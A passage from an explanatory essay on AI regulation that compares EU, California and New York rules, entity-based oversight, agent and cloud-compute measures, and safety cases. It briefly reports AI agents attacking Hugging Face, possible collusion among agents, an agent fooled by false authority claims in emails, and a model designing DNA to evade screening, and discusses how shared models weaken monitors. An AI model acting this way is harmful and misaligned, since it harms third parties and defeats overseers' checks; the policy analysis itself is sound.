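| The environment and what the model knew | A known flaw in V8, with its patch | An unknown flaw on a network that people are defending |
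| How many instances ran and whether they could communicate | One attempt at a time | A group that shares its discoveries |
| Who ran the test and with what access | METR, for ten business days | What a longer test would find |

The report should also give the number of runs, which matters most when nothing went wrong. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour in that setup could still be as high as about 1 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit of $3/n$. The rate could be higher in a different harness.

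### The European definitions

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and people can integrate it into many systems.

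Recital 97, which helps interpret the articles, says that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. By this definition, Mistral's Large 4 is a model and Le Chat is a system. The kitchen wholesaler's ordering agent is also a system, even though nobody chats with it, because a user interface is only one example of a further component.

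Under the EU AI Act, the duties that apply to an AI system depend mainly on its purpose. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk whatever model it uses. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a model's training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

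Under the Act, neither Mistral nor the wholesaler has a specific duty to test whether the wholesaler's agent obeys its 500-euro limit. Mistral has the duties for the model, and the wholesaler has few duties for the system because ordering saucepans isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The Act as adopted in 2024 also has no separate definition of an agent, and its definition of a system doesn't settle whether 400 agents with a shared memory store are one system or 400.

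Even the rules for models take some account of what surrounds them. When the European Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it can consider the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Under its safety chapter, developers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the software others might build around the model and the computing power available when it runs. Their tests should use harnesses and tools at least as good as those likely misusers have, and should reflect how customers will use the model. This is close to the maximum over systems defined earlier, but limited to systems the developer can foresee. These rules still apply to the model, but a developer that tested only a bare chat version would not be following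 the Code.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

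The law uses "model" unusually broadly. It defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from input how to generate outputs, which is nearly the EU's definition of a system. It also covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and OpenAI's agents were running internally when they attacked Hugging Face. But it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to that harm. Applying this exclusion to an agent might require working out how much the weights and the harness each contributed to an accident.

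New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million in computing. It also covered some cheaper models trained to imitate them. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, partly by adding a revenue threshold for developers.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, while California counts a model as a frontier model only above $10^{26}$. At six operations per token for each of its 49 billion active parameters, Mistral's Large 4 would pass the EU threshold after about 34 trillion tokens of training text and the California threshold after about 340 trillion. It could therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU without counting as a frontier model in California.

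### Why regulate models, and why not?

Only a few companies can afford frontier training runs. Goemans and colleagues point out that this made those companies the main place to manage risk. A regulator can ask a handful of developers to test their models and protect the weights before thousands of other firms build products on them. Many risks also arise in training, and customers can't easily find or fix them. If a model tends to deceive its users, it makes little sense to leave each user to deal with that.

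The criticisms start with how to decide which models to cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training computation is becoming a poor sign of what a model can do. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The threshold also leaves out the computation a customer uses to run a model, although this can greatly improve the results.

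Training computation is also hard to define. Developers often use one model to write training text for another, and it isn't obvious whether that computing should count. It's also unclear whether to count the work lost when a training run fails and restarts. Continual learning makes the problem worse, because the computing used to serve customers might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think these questions are unanswerable, but companies would have a reason to choose whichever answers kept them just below the threshold.

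A law could apply to any model with a clearly dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Two objections are that people still disagree about how to recognise such properties, and that the law would give developers a reason not to look for them.

Some risks also come from a combination of models. A company might have a very capable agent that lacks dangerous information about viruses and a much weaker model that has it. Each could look acceptable alone, but the agent could get the information from the weaker model. Hundreds of small models working together could be more dangerous than one large model, even if none crosses the threshold.

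Ball and Ramakrishnan think that regulating uses instead would often be worse. They discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. It defined "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm selects who sees the ad.

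### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the organisations that build the most powerful AI. In their sample text, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. It could cover how these developers train and store their models, guard their secrets, vet their staff and use AI internally.

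They compare AI developers to banks rather than to drug makers. It makes sense to approve one drug at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's bad decisions can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. They think AI is more like banking because a company has to keep monitoring and protecting a model after release, and "there is no such thing as a safe model per se".

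The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for their argument. A regulator that examined how OpenAI handles alerts might have found that its teams weren't passing on warnings about the message board, which no test of the weights could have revealed.

This approach also has practical problems. Goemans and colleagues support it as a foundation but warn that it works poorly for open-weight models, where many people share responsibility. Licences can protect established companies from competition, and internal rules can become a formality. The $1 billion threshold would exempt start-ups, but also a small team that builds a much better harness for a downloaded model. A regulator would still have to decide which research counts towards the $1 billion, although a company's spending would probably be easier to track than the computing used for each model.

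SB 53 combines the two approaches by using training computation to identify the models it covers and revenue to identify the companies with the most duties. The strictest rules apply only to companies that meet both tests, so the law would still not cover a rich developer whose dangerous models all fell below the computation threshold.

### Systems, agents and cloud computing

Goemans and colleagues want to keep model regulation and add rules at other points. One proposal is that a company selling a system much more capable than the model inside it, such as a coding agent, should test that system and add safeguards, as model developers do now. The model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests did and didn't cover. Most language apps and customer service bots would not need this testing.

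The main difficulty is finding the few important systems among a huge number of products. Free software makes this harder. Each owner of OpenClaw, for example, chooses the model and tools, so a test of the software as its makers distribute it would not cover many of the systems people run.

Rules for agents would cover what they may do and how they interact. Operators could limit an agent's access, give it a unique identity and make it communicate with other agents in standard ways. Goemans and colleagues also want more tests of groups of agents, because testing one model can't show whether agents will collude. But an identity helps only if others check it, and at least one agent in the Hugging Face attack failed to do so.

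The third proposal is that companies renting out computing power should watch for misuse. They could check who their customers are, scan some activity for signs of dangerous work, or look for unusual amounts of computing. A provider might inspect a customer's logs only if two of these signals appeared together. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge serious obstacles, including privacy law, cost and the need for rival providers to cooperate.

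Looking for unusual amounts of computing may not work well. In AISI's simulation of a well-protected company, the median cost per successful attack was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than GPT-6 Astra. A cloud provider wouldn't notice a bill that small. Heavy use is also weak evidence of misuse, since Anthropic legitimately runs about 30,000 agents at once. And a government that steals weights can run them on its own machines.

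Because all of these measures can fail, Goemans and colleagues also recommend making society more resilient. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. AI may weaken that defence too. When Mythos 5.1 was tested on designing DNA fragments that get past screening and assemble into a virus, it met all the criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether the designs would work biologically.

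Critics could reasonably say that so many proposals would overstretch regulators. Goemans and colleagues don't claim that all of them are ready to use. They want researchers to study now which ones are feasible, rather than wait until rules for models have failed. This reasoning supports studying the proposals more strongly than it supports putting them all into law now.

### Judging a system where people use it

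Safety engineers have long used an alternative approach, starting with the harm that could occur in a particular place and tracing its possible causes. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which needs different safeguards in a care home and a factory. In the care home it may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers need to limit its force. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy.

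Engineers sometimes assess a component without knowing where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor, because the engineers had to analyse every arrangement a car might have, such as one motor at each wheel or two at the back. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses, and its developer can't list them all. A firm that assesses its own ordering agent, however, usually can't inspect how the model works, and established methods require more knowledge of the design than anyone has for a large language model.

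One proposal is to connect the two kinds of assessment through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The model's developer would supply evidence about its abilities, failures and safeguards, and the firm deploying it would use that evidence in an argument about its own system. For the ordering agent, the developer might report how often the model obeys false claims of authority in emails. The wholesaler would then have to show that its software enforces the 500-euro limit even when the model is fooled. Researchers still have to work out how to use general findings about a model to identify specific failures in a particular use.

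The numbers also need context. In traditional safety engineering, the target for dangerous failures may be one in a million hours of operation or less, while attempts to get round AI safeguards can succeed tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues point out that this might still be acceptable in some uses, depending on what other protections exist. Suppose that harm requires $n$ barriers to fail, that each fails independently with probability $p$, and that a common cause defeats all of them with probability $c$. The chance of harm is then

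$$P = c + (1-c)p^n$$

If four barriers each fail 3 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, the probability that all four fail is about 0.8 in a million. If a common cause defeats all four once in 1,000 attempts, that probability rises to about one in 1,000, and a fifth barrier hardly changes it. One possible common cause is using the same model for the agent and the monitors that check it. The operator would gain more from using a different model for at least one monitor, preferably one trained on different data, than from adding a fifth barrier.
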